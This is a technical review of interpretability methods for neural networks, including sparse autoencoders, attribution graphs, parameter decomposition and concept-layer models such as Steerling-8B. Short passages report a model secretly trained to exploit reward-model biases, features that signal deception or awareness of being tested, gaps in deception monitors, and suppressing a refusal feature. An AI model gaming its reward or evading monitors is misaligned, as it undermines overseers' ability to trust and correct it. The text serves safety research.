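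The argument is weakest where it infers what explanations can achieve from what training rewards. Standard training doesn't reward a network for having a simple and true explanation, but networks can have properties that training doesn't directly reward. For example, the model that McGrath and colleagues studied learned to compensate for missing layers, even though its developers never switched off parts of it during training. Some studies of single neurons suggest that a network could likewise become readable without being trained to be.

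A low training loss is not evidence for any particular explanation, so each explanation needs its own test. The proofs cover only single layers and tiny networks, and the measurements show only that particular tests can mislead, so neither shows that every explanation made after training is unreliable. Researchers do not yet know whether a large language model has one best account of how it works.

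## Methods that take a trained network apart

Because several functions can share the same neurons and parameters, many researchers look for other units in which to describe a trained network. Shi and colleagues sort these methods into four families. Probes test for a named property in a layer's activations. Sparse autoencoders rebuild the activations from a few learned directions. Transcoders approximate part of the network in a more readable form, which lets researchers trace an output back through it. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights.

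All four methods have produced striking examples, but some examples support stronger claims than others. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, and the table applies them to an internal feature for French text.

| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Present | The activations contain information about whether the text is French | Some procedure predicts French better with the activations than without them |
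| 2. Readable | A stated kind of procedure, such as a linear map, can recover the feature | The recovered values reach a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identified | A particular direction is the one that represents French | The direction matches the network's own |
| 4. Replaceable | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The network behaves the same with the reconstruction in place |
| 5. Used | The feature affects behaviour | Changing the feature changes the output through the claimed pathway |
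| 6. Explanatory | The account describes the computation | It predicts the results of changes that played no part in fitting it |

A method can reach one level without reaching the ones below it. For example, a reconstruction may preserve the network's behaviour even if none of the reconstruction's directions match the network's.

### Probes

To look for French with a linear probe, researchers run the network on texts labelled by language and record one layer's activations h. They then fit weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c is high for French and low for other languages. If the probe works on new texts, the layer contains information about French that a linear map can read, which establishes the first two levels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* dates the height of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued grammatical and other information in many networks.

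A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Probes can succeed even on a network with random parameters, because such a network still passes on much of its input. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to predict chess moves from lists of earlier moves. Probes on an untrained network predicted whether castling was still allowed with a score of 0.89 out of 1, probably because castling rights depend on how far the game has gone.

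Interventions can provide evidence of whether a network uses what a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) restricted probes to a few neurons and found single neurons that detected French. Removing one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The neuron may matter less in the larger model, or other parts of the model may compensate when it is removed.

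Makelov and colleagues (2025) extended the work on the sentences about Mary and John that GPT-2 small completes with the right name. Earlier research had established which properties of these sentences matter, such as which name comes first. For each value of a property, Makelov and colleagues took the average activation and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Rebuilding activations from these directions preserved the model's answers, and removing the directions destroyed those answers. Editing two of the directions could reproduce the effect of copying in activations from a different sentence. This is evidence at levels 4 and 5, but only for a task that researchers already understood well.

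### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes features without any labels. It is a small network that copies a layer's activations x through a much wider layer, in which only a few units are active at once. Each unit has a strength fᵢ and a direction dᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) and x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

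‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the error in the copy x̂. The second penalises active units, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, an SAE could have a small penalty just because its strengths were tiny and its directions long. The units are candidates for the features the network itself uses.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Individual features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, errors in code, flattery of the user or deception. Many responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the researchers had trained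 the SAEs only on text. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into a feature for deception, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

Researchers can steer a model by setting a feature's strength to a chosen value while the model generates text. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, this changed the output in ways that matched the features' descriptions. Shi and colleagues count this as level 5 evidence for the individual features tested, but note that the researchers tuned the strengths by hand and presented selected successes.

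In another test, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers added a harmful intention to the questions, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Suppressing a single feature for refusal raised it to 93%. Anthropic reported no broad test of what else the suppression affected.

SAE steering did much worse in a systematic comparison. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of making two of Google's Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, read fluently and still followed the user's instructions.

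| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a very small change to the activations | 0.543 |
| Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Raising an SAE feature | 0.165 |

Part of the problem was choosing the right feature. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features using labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions, SAE steering performed nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method, though still worse than prompting.

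SAEs also did worse than simple probes at detecting concepts that researchers had named in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary probes in each of four conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. In the chess networks, the best SAE features classified properties of the board with an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.98 for ordinary probes. Neither comparison tests the main reason to train an SAE, which is to find features that nobody had thought of.

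### Features with holes in them

The penalty on active features can make an SAE misrepresent a network even when it reconstructs the activations perfectly. Suppose a network has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", with directions of length 1 at right angles. Both are present with strength 1 whenever the word is "short". An SAE that learns the two directions separately incurs a penalty of 2λ on that word. It can instead learn a combined direction for "short" that includes "starts with S", and leave its S feature inactive on that word. The reconstruction is equally exact, but the combined direction has length √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an S feature that does not activate on "short".

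Researchers call this absorption, and Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Removing the feature for "short" lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to other letters, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Someone who looked only at the words that activated the S feature would have seen a good detector and missed the gap. A deception monitor could have a similar gap wherever a more specific feature takes over.

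Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by also requiring the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activations on its own. In Gemma 2 2B, this cut the measured absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by 2 percentage points.

Larger SAEs also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. Makelov and colleagues showed that these splits need not reflect real distinctions in the network, so we can't infer how many features it has from the number in an SAE. They generated artificial activations from two clusters and found that, for a wide range of penalties, an SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed directions achieved a lower loss than the best SAE with two directions.

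An SAE with exactly the right directions can still get their strengths wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* with the triangle of three features in two dimensions. If the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. If only one feature is present, it returns the correct strength. They conclude that full recovery generally requires features so rare that they almost never occur together. Their guarantee for that case holds only if no two directions point partly the same way. A layer can hold at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the much denser packing that superposition allows.

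### Do separate runs find the same features?

If an SAE finds the network's own features, a second SAE trained from different random starting values should find them too. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs with 3,072 features each and found that 94% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. The directions of two matched features could still be up to 46 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are very unlikely to be that close, but directions 46 degrees apart are far from identical.

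Agreement between runs also depends on the training objective. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained some SAEs only to preserve the network's output, and these learned different features in each run. When the objective also included matching later activations, the features were stable.

The unstable features may be less important. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the output. The others mostly responded to rare details of wording and had little effect individually. But as a group they covered much the same set of directions in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

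### What an SAE leaves out

The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. More features would probably help, but in the SAE with 34 million features, 65% of them never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to results from SAEs of increasing size for Gemma 2 9B and extrapolated that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the SAE became.

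A direction's variance is also a poor measure of how much it affects the network's output. In one layer, Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE used 593 features for a single direction with very high variance. Replacing the activations along that direction hardly changed the output, except at the first token. An SAE they trained on the network's output as well as its activations used only two features for that direction.

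A small part of the activations can also have a large effect on a model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) isolated a component that accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in how a model represented various concepts. Swapping this component for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%. The missing 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet could therefore be almost irrelevant or contain something crucial, and we can't tell which from the variance figure alone.

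### Scores that barely depend on training

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores show that an SAE has learned a network's features. They froze one part of the SAE at its random starting values, either the directions or the encoder, which computes the strengths, and trained the rest normally. In another version, the directions could move, but no more than about 37 degrees from where they started.

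| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a model's answer by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. The restricted SAEs were still partly trained, and the parts that could change may have adapted to the random ones. Training also mattered more on some tests. The gap in detection grew to between 3% and 8% of the trained SAE's score when five features were used for each concept instead of one. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen directions were much worse at controlling the model's answers on the sentences about Mary and John.

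Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. Another type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. Nobody knows which of these cases a real language model resembles.

Even a set of correct features isn't guaranteed a high score. Chanin (2026) ran one standard test on a set of correct features with their exact strengths, and 11 of 35 trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored higher than that set.

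The evidence for SAEs is strongest at level 5, where changing particular features had the expected effects. It is weakest at level 3, identifying the network's features, even though that is the method's purpose.

Researchers can still use SAEs to look for problems without settling which features are the network's own. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, such as signs that a model has noticed it is being tested. The main practical difficulty is that even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of them about grammar or particular words. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole message before training the SAE. A language model judged that the averaged features described a message more fully in 77% of comparisons. They were worse for picking out the right message from ten, succeeding 74% of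 the time compared with 95%.

### Tracing one output through an imitation

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network but not how the network computes one layer's features from those of earlier layers. A transcoder instead imitates a layer of neurons by predicting the layer's output from its input. It uses many learned features, only a few of which are active at once.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ with input x, the strengths a and the predicted output ŷ are

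a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)) and ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k up to ℓ.

E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises ‖ŷ − y‖² plus a penalty on active features, where y is the layer's real output. The attention layers stay as they are.

Ameisen and colleagues first built an imitation of a small 18-layer model by replacing all its neurons with features. With 10 million features, the imitation and the original had the same most likely next token for 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. The average error in the layers' outputs was 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for a 30-million-feature imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

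An imitation that so often gives a different answer can't explain every answer of the original, so the researchers adjusted it to each prompt that they wanted to study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt.
2. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their values for this prompt. Do the same for the numbers that the model divides by when it normalises its activations.
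3. Wherever the imitation's output differs from the original's, add an error term equal to the difference.
4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output. This is its strength times a weight that holds for this prompt.
5. Drop the features and connections that matter least.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on the way to one output.

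After the third step, the imitation matches the original exactly, but only because the error terms make up the difference. Suppose a number in a layer's output is really 10 and the imitation gives 8. Adding an error term of 2 corrects it. If we change the input, the true number might fall to 3 and the imitation's to 5. Adding the old error term then gives 7, which is further from the true number than the uncorrected 5.

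An attribution graph is therefore a local explanation. Like LIME and SHAP, it approximates the model around a single input, but it includes internal steps that they ignore. Ameisen and colleagues compare their adjusted imitation to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

When the researchers changed activations in both the adjusted imitation and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but these still need to be tested in the original model.

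### What the graphs revealed about Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

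The researchers tested the two-step path in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence at level 5, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer to match.

In another case, the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it started the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

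They also studied a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers. One bias was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing features related to these biases reduced the model's probability of beginning such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The interventions were also less precise than the graphs. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect, so they tested each graph's overall explanation rather than its individual connections.

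One cause of the failures is error terms, which nobody can interpret. In the 18-layer model, 39% of the influence on the output, weighted by path strength, passed through them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, error terms accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words, so the graph couldn't explain the refusal.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves other computations out of the graph. When the model correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter B but not how it had picked 1945. Anthropic has since extended the method to trace attention, though much about attention remains unexplained.

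Transcoder features split as SAE features do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. They grouped related features by hand to make the graphs readable, which takes a lot of work and depends on the researcher's judgement.

The adjusted imitation satisfies level 4 automatically when its error terms are included, so matching the output is weak evidence, and it falls well short of that level without them. The successful interventions reach level 5 for particular steps, and the accurate predictions of effects a layer or so later are partial evidence at level 6.

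### Splitting the weights

Transcoders replace a network's parameters with new ones, so a graph of their features doesn't show which original parameters do what. Parameter decomposition writes the original weights as a sum of parts, each meant to do one thing.

The earlier network for French and dogs shows how this can separate functions that share every parameter. Its neurons are a = f₁ + f₂ and b = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ stands for French and f₂ for dogs. If the output is 3a + b, its weights (3, 1) can be split into (2, 2) and (1, −1). The first part contributes 2a + 2b = 4f₁ and the second contributes a − b = 2f₂, so each part depends on only one feature. On a French text that mentions no dog, removing the second part would not change the output.

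In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance, so the method looks for parts that the network can do without on most inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u v′ + Δ.

Each component u v′ responds to one pattern in the layer's input, given by v, and produces output along one direction, u. Δ is whatever remains. A second network gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Components with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

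The test has to cover removal "in any combination" because components can cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unused. Removing only one changes the number, which shows that both are active.

There are too many combinations to test them all, so training tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most. In both cases, the loss penalises changes to the output. Further terms penalise having many important components on a token, components that are important on many tokens, and a large Δ. Bushnaq and colleagues added the second of these terms after finding signs that some components did two unrelated jobs.

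They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 components, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. Processing a token took 205 components on average. The table gives the model's loss in predicting text.

| Version of the model | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Unimportant components weakened at random | 2.84 |
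| Unimportant components removed | 2.94 |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Keeping only the important components removes most of the improvement from the rest of its training.

Many components were easy to describe. Some spanned several attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time, and two of these components detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. Because this edit changed the network's own weights, it provides a kind of level 5 evidence that the other families rarely provide.

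The components also seem to split less than the features of transcoders. When the researchers varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew with the number available. The method also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same goal.

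The requirement about combinations holds only in part. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging way to remove components marked as unimportant, the divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the altered model's predictions had little to do with the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it wouldn't necessarily be desirable to resist such searches completely, but the result shows that these components can still matter together.

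Parameter decomposition aims at level 6, and earlier versions recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some with features in superposition. For language models, the evidence comes from one small model, and Shi and colleagues note that no outside group has checked it. Researchers have published SAEs for Gemma 2 models with about 30 to 400 times as many parameters. No one has tested parameter decomposition on a network where researchers already know which connections are useful and which are only interference between overlapping features.

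## Models built to be explained

An alternative to explaining a network after training is to use a model that people can follow from the start. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for a person to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argued that trying to explain these models in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm, and that inherently interpretable models should replace them.

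The case for interpretable models depends on their accuracy. If an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box, there is little reason to accept the black box and an approximate explanation of it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) puts the burden of proof on people who use black boxes. It argues that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, that most practitioners never try to build an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

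Semenova and colleagues showed in 2022, in work cited by Madsen and colleagues, that many models with different structures often predict about equally well on the same data. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Nobody can prove that an accurate and readable model exists for every task, but this finding makes it more plausible for many tasks. It also explains why retraining a model can change the reasons given to the same loan applicant.

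The argument is harder to apply to images and language, because a single pixel doesn't mean anything to a person the way a column in a loan table does. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, replies to Rudin that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". That seems right, since no model small enough to read can write fluent text. But this objection only rules out replacing the whole model, and researchers have also tried keeping a large network and making one part of it readable.

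### Predictions built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has two parts. The first is an ordinary neural network that takes the input x and computes a strength for each named concept in a list, c = φ(x). The second computes the output from those strengths alone, y = ψ(c), usually by multiplying each strength by a weight and adding the results. Training requires correct labels for the concepts as well as for the output.

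Suppose a lender's network reads applicants' letters and gives each of two concepts a strength between 0 and 1. The lender approves anyone who scores 2 or more.

| Concept | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady job | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | −4 | −2.0 |
| Score | | | 2.5 |

The contributions add up exactly to the score because the model computes the score by adding them. They also predict how the score will change if a concept's strength changes. If an employee learns that the missed payments were the bank's mistake and sets that strength to 0, the score rises by exactly 2.

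The network that produced the 0.9 and the 0.5 is as opaque as any other. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can still understand the last step by itself, just as they can learn to use a thermostat without knowing any electronics. The paper calls a system interpretable to a user who can accurately forecast its outputs. Checking this directly for 20 yes-or-no variables would require testing over a million cases, but a single step that depends on two or three variables has only a few cases to test.

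This explains how the concepts affected the score, but not why an applicant whose letter described a permanent job got only 0.4 for "steady job". The opaque part of the model produced the 0.4, so the lender would need a post-hoc method to find the reason.

A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't indicate, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the lender's network learns to give women a strength of 0.7 for jobs where it would give men 0.9, because this helps it predict the outcomes in its training data. A woman with the same job and the same missed payments would then score 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the lender would refuse her. The explanation would attribute the refusal to her job. Its arithmetic would be exact and would correctly give the effect of changing the strength, but she wouldn't learn from it that her gender had made the difference.

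Koh and colleagues reduced leakage by training the two parts separately and giving the second part the correct concept labels during training. Errors in the output then can't cause the first part to encode extra information in the concept strengths. The drawback is that the second part learns from correct labels but receives imperfect strengths in use.

Lobet and Chiaromonte's *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) avoids learned concepts because people have to interpret them. Its image networks compute a new set of weights for each image, multiply each pixel by its weight, and build the output from the sum. The features are therefore easy to see, but the computation of the weights is opaque.

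They tested several versions on artificial images in which they knew which pixels showed the object. One version classified the images accurately, but its weights were hardly better than chance at marking the object. Its early layers seem to have computed the answer, which then passed through weights that added up correctly. Versions with later layers better suited to images did much better. An exact sum therefore doesn't by itself show what a network relied on.

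### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They call a model inherently interpretable for stated questions and interventions if its training produces models that meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling-8B is meant to meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nativeness | The variables that get scores are part of the computation that produces the output | A concept layer sits just before the output |
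| Agreement | The scores predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance | Each token's score is a sum of contributions |
| Validity | Training included the kinds of change that the interventions make | The model trains on masked text and, later, on activations with concepts added |
| Interpretation | Each description is accurate about what its variable encodes | The model learns from text with concept labels |
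| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Training discourages use of the unexplained remainder |

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a vector h, and each possible token has its own fixed vector W. The token's score is the dot product of the two. Steerling-8B splits h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

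Here kᵢ is the strength of the i-th of the model's 33,732 named concepts, and Kᵢ is its direction. The second sum has the same form and covers about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is the remainder. Taking the dot product of each term with W splits the token's score in the same way.

Suppose h has two dimensions and there are two named concepts and no unnamed ones. The named concepts have directions (2, 0) and (1, 1) and strengths 0.9 and 0.5, and the remainder is (0, 0.5). For a token with W = (1, 2), the concepts contribute 1.8 and 1.5 and the remainder contributes 1, for a total of 4.3.

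The total would be the same even if the strengths were wrong. If the model had given the first concept a strength of 0.4, the remainder would have been (1, 0.5), and the three contributions would have been 0.8, 1.5 and 2, which also add up to 4.3. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that with the remainder included, the layer passes h on unchanged. The sum alone doesn't show that the model relies on the concepts. Researchers could split the last layer of any language model this way, for example with a sparse autoencoder's features and its error.

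The difference has to come from training. Steerling-8B's training randomly deletes parts of the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't depend on it too heavily. The loss also rewards strengths that match the concept labels and penalises linear overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. To limit leakage, the model at first uses the correct concept labels in place of its own predictions, then gradually switches to the predictions because no labels will be available when people use it.

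A language model tagged 44 million passages, and the researchers grouped about 14 million different tags into the final list of concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages. A language model rated these labels at an average of only 2.94 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 meant that a concept was at least minimally present.

People saw the words most associated with each of 34 concepts and rated how well various names fitted. The automated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. These ratings suggest that the automated names describe the labelled text well, but the interpretation condition also requires them to describe what the model's own variables encode. As a partial test of this, Madsen and colleagues took the tokens that each concept's direction favours most and had a language model rate how well they matched the name.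 The ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5, but a concept that also carried hidden information about gender could still score well.

### Masked words as a baseline

Steerling-8B also scores the importance of each word in its prompt. Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in text where a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a mask token. Masking a word is therefore a valid way to measure its importance.

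Agreement between the defined and computed scores is less certain. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the change in output when the mask token replaces it, but they compute scores with Integrated Gradients, moving gradually from the mask token's vector to the word's. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, because each position in a training text holds either the mask or a word, never a mixture, though they describe the path as made up of states that the model was trained on.

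Even exact masking can miss a redundant input, as occlusion did with the fire alarms. If either of two words in a prompt is enough to produce the answer, masking only one does not change the answer.

### How much the concepts explain

Steerling-8B's concepts accounted for 87.6% of the prediction after the model's main training, and the remainder accounted for 12.4%. Further training to follow instructions raised the concepts' share to 89.3%. Both figures include unnamed concepts, so the named concepts' share may be much lower.

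The measure also adds up the absolute values of the contributions, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. Suppose the named concepts contribute 10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones contribute −9.9 and the remainder contributes 0.9. The measure attributes 96% of the prediction to the concepts, although the named and unnamed concepts together supply only 0.1 of the total score of 1.

Removing the remainder is a better test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release in February, reports that doing so had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the concepts, named and unnamed, carry most of the information those tasks need. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model with no remainder, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.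 They kept the remainder because of this loss of accuracy.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer takes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues compared the model with open models of similar size, whose training used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six benchmarks, some of them different, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

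| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scored about 11% below the average of the others, which is respectable given its smaller training budget. The instruction version had a gap of about 26%. All of these models are small and well behind current frontier models.

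The models also differ in their training data and design, so the table doesn't show how much the concept layer alone worsens performance. Madsen and colleagues tested that more directly by training smaller models with and without the layer on the same data. They found that the layer raised the loss slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with computing power. However, the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of the computing power used to train Steerling-8B. The layer also makes up most of the smallest models, which distorts the trend. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted by their best fit to the smaller models.

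### Missing structure or shared parameters

Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods fail because they rely on structure that training never created, such as units with fixed meanings or sensible responses to missing words. On this view, shared parameters aren't the root of the problem.

Some of the evidence favours this diagnosis over entanglement. SHAP can mislead people even about a model whose only input is savings, which has no functions to disentangle. Steerling-8B is also still entangled, because the layers before its concepts are those of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its concept layer has about 135,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, although Madsen and colleagues write that the layer avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction. The model can still output the strength of each concept,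 because it computes the strengths separately before adding the directions together. People can use these strengths to answer some questions about the model despite the sharing.

Ordinary networks have some readable structure, so the diagnosis goes too far if it means they have none. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that represent Texas, although nobody trained it to have them.

Even when the structure is built into a model, its explanations can still depend on chance in training. Madsen and colleagues fix the list of concepts beforehand so that every training run uses the same terms. But if two concepts nearly always occur together, models from different runs may still rely on different ones, and the impossibility proof by Caraker and colleagues would then apply to rankings of concepts too.

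### Networks with few connections

Weight-sparse networks address parameter sharing directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them one at a time.

For several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each network as they could while keeping the behaviour. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models (models without this restriction) with similar loss. Removing only the circuit from the full network severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

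*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks had an interpretable role, far more than in dense ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that training can reduce entanglement.

The 16-fold figure compares models with similar loss, so it doesn't account for the extra size or training a sparse model may need to reach that loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes these networks as keeping only "some language modeling capability".

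Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. Researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. But the sparse model is an imitation, so they would still have to check any explanation they found there against the dense model, as they do with transcoders.

### Moving the decision outside the network

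Leonelli proposes using a language model to read documents but not to make the decision. In an example about welfare benefits, the language model reads an application and suggests values for variables such as employment and income. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, then calculates whether the applicant is likely to be eligible. Experts would draw up the diagram beforehand from the legal rules, so an applicant could challenge a particular value or link.

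The language model's reading would change the probabilities, but other evidence could still raise or lower them. Suppose that 20% of applicants are unemployed, and that the language model is six times as likely to report unemployment when it is true as when it is false. A report of unemployment then raises the probability that an applicant is unemployed from 20% to 60% (odds of 0.25 to 1.5).

The Bayesian network could also catch inconsistencies. In Leonelli's example, the language model reports that an applicant is unemployed but also detects weak signs of a regular income. The Bayesian network flags the conflict, and the language model rechecks the income evidence and finds no regular income. The final probability that the applicant is eligible is 87%.

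This design follows Rudin's proposal for the decision itself but leaves the reading to a large language model. It is not yet a working system, and nobody has a reliable way to turn a language model's token probabilities into ratios like the six above. The reading step also stays opaque. If the language model regularly misreads how some applicants describe their circumstances, the Bayesian network will calculate correctly from wrong values. Leonelli warns that officials may trust such a result more than a language model's answer alone, because it comes with an orderly record.

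### Questions outside the guarantee

A built-in explanation is reliable at most for the questions and interventions its designers planned for. Madsen and colleagues found this when they tried to steer Steerling-8B after its first stage of training. Adding a concept's direction to the activations should have made the model write about that concept, but for about a third of concepts, the concept's strength stayed near zero no matter how strongly they added the direction.

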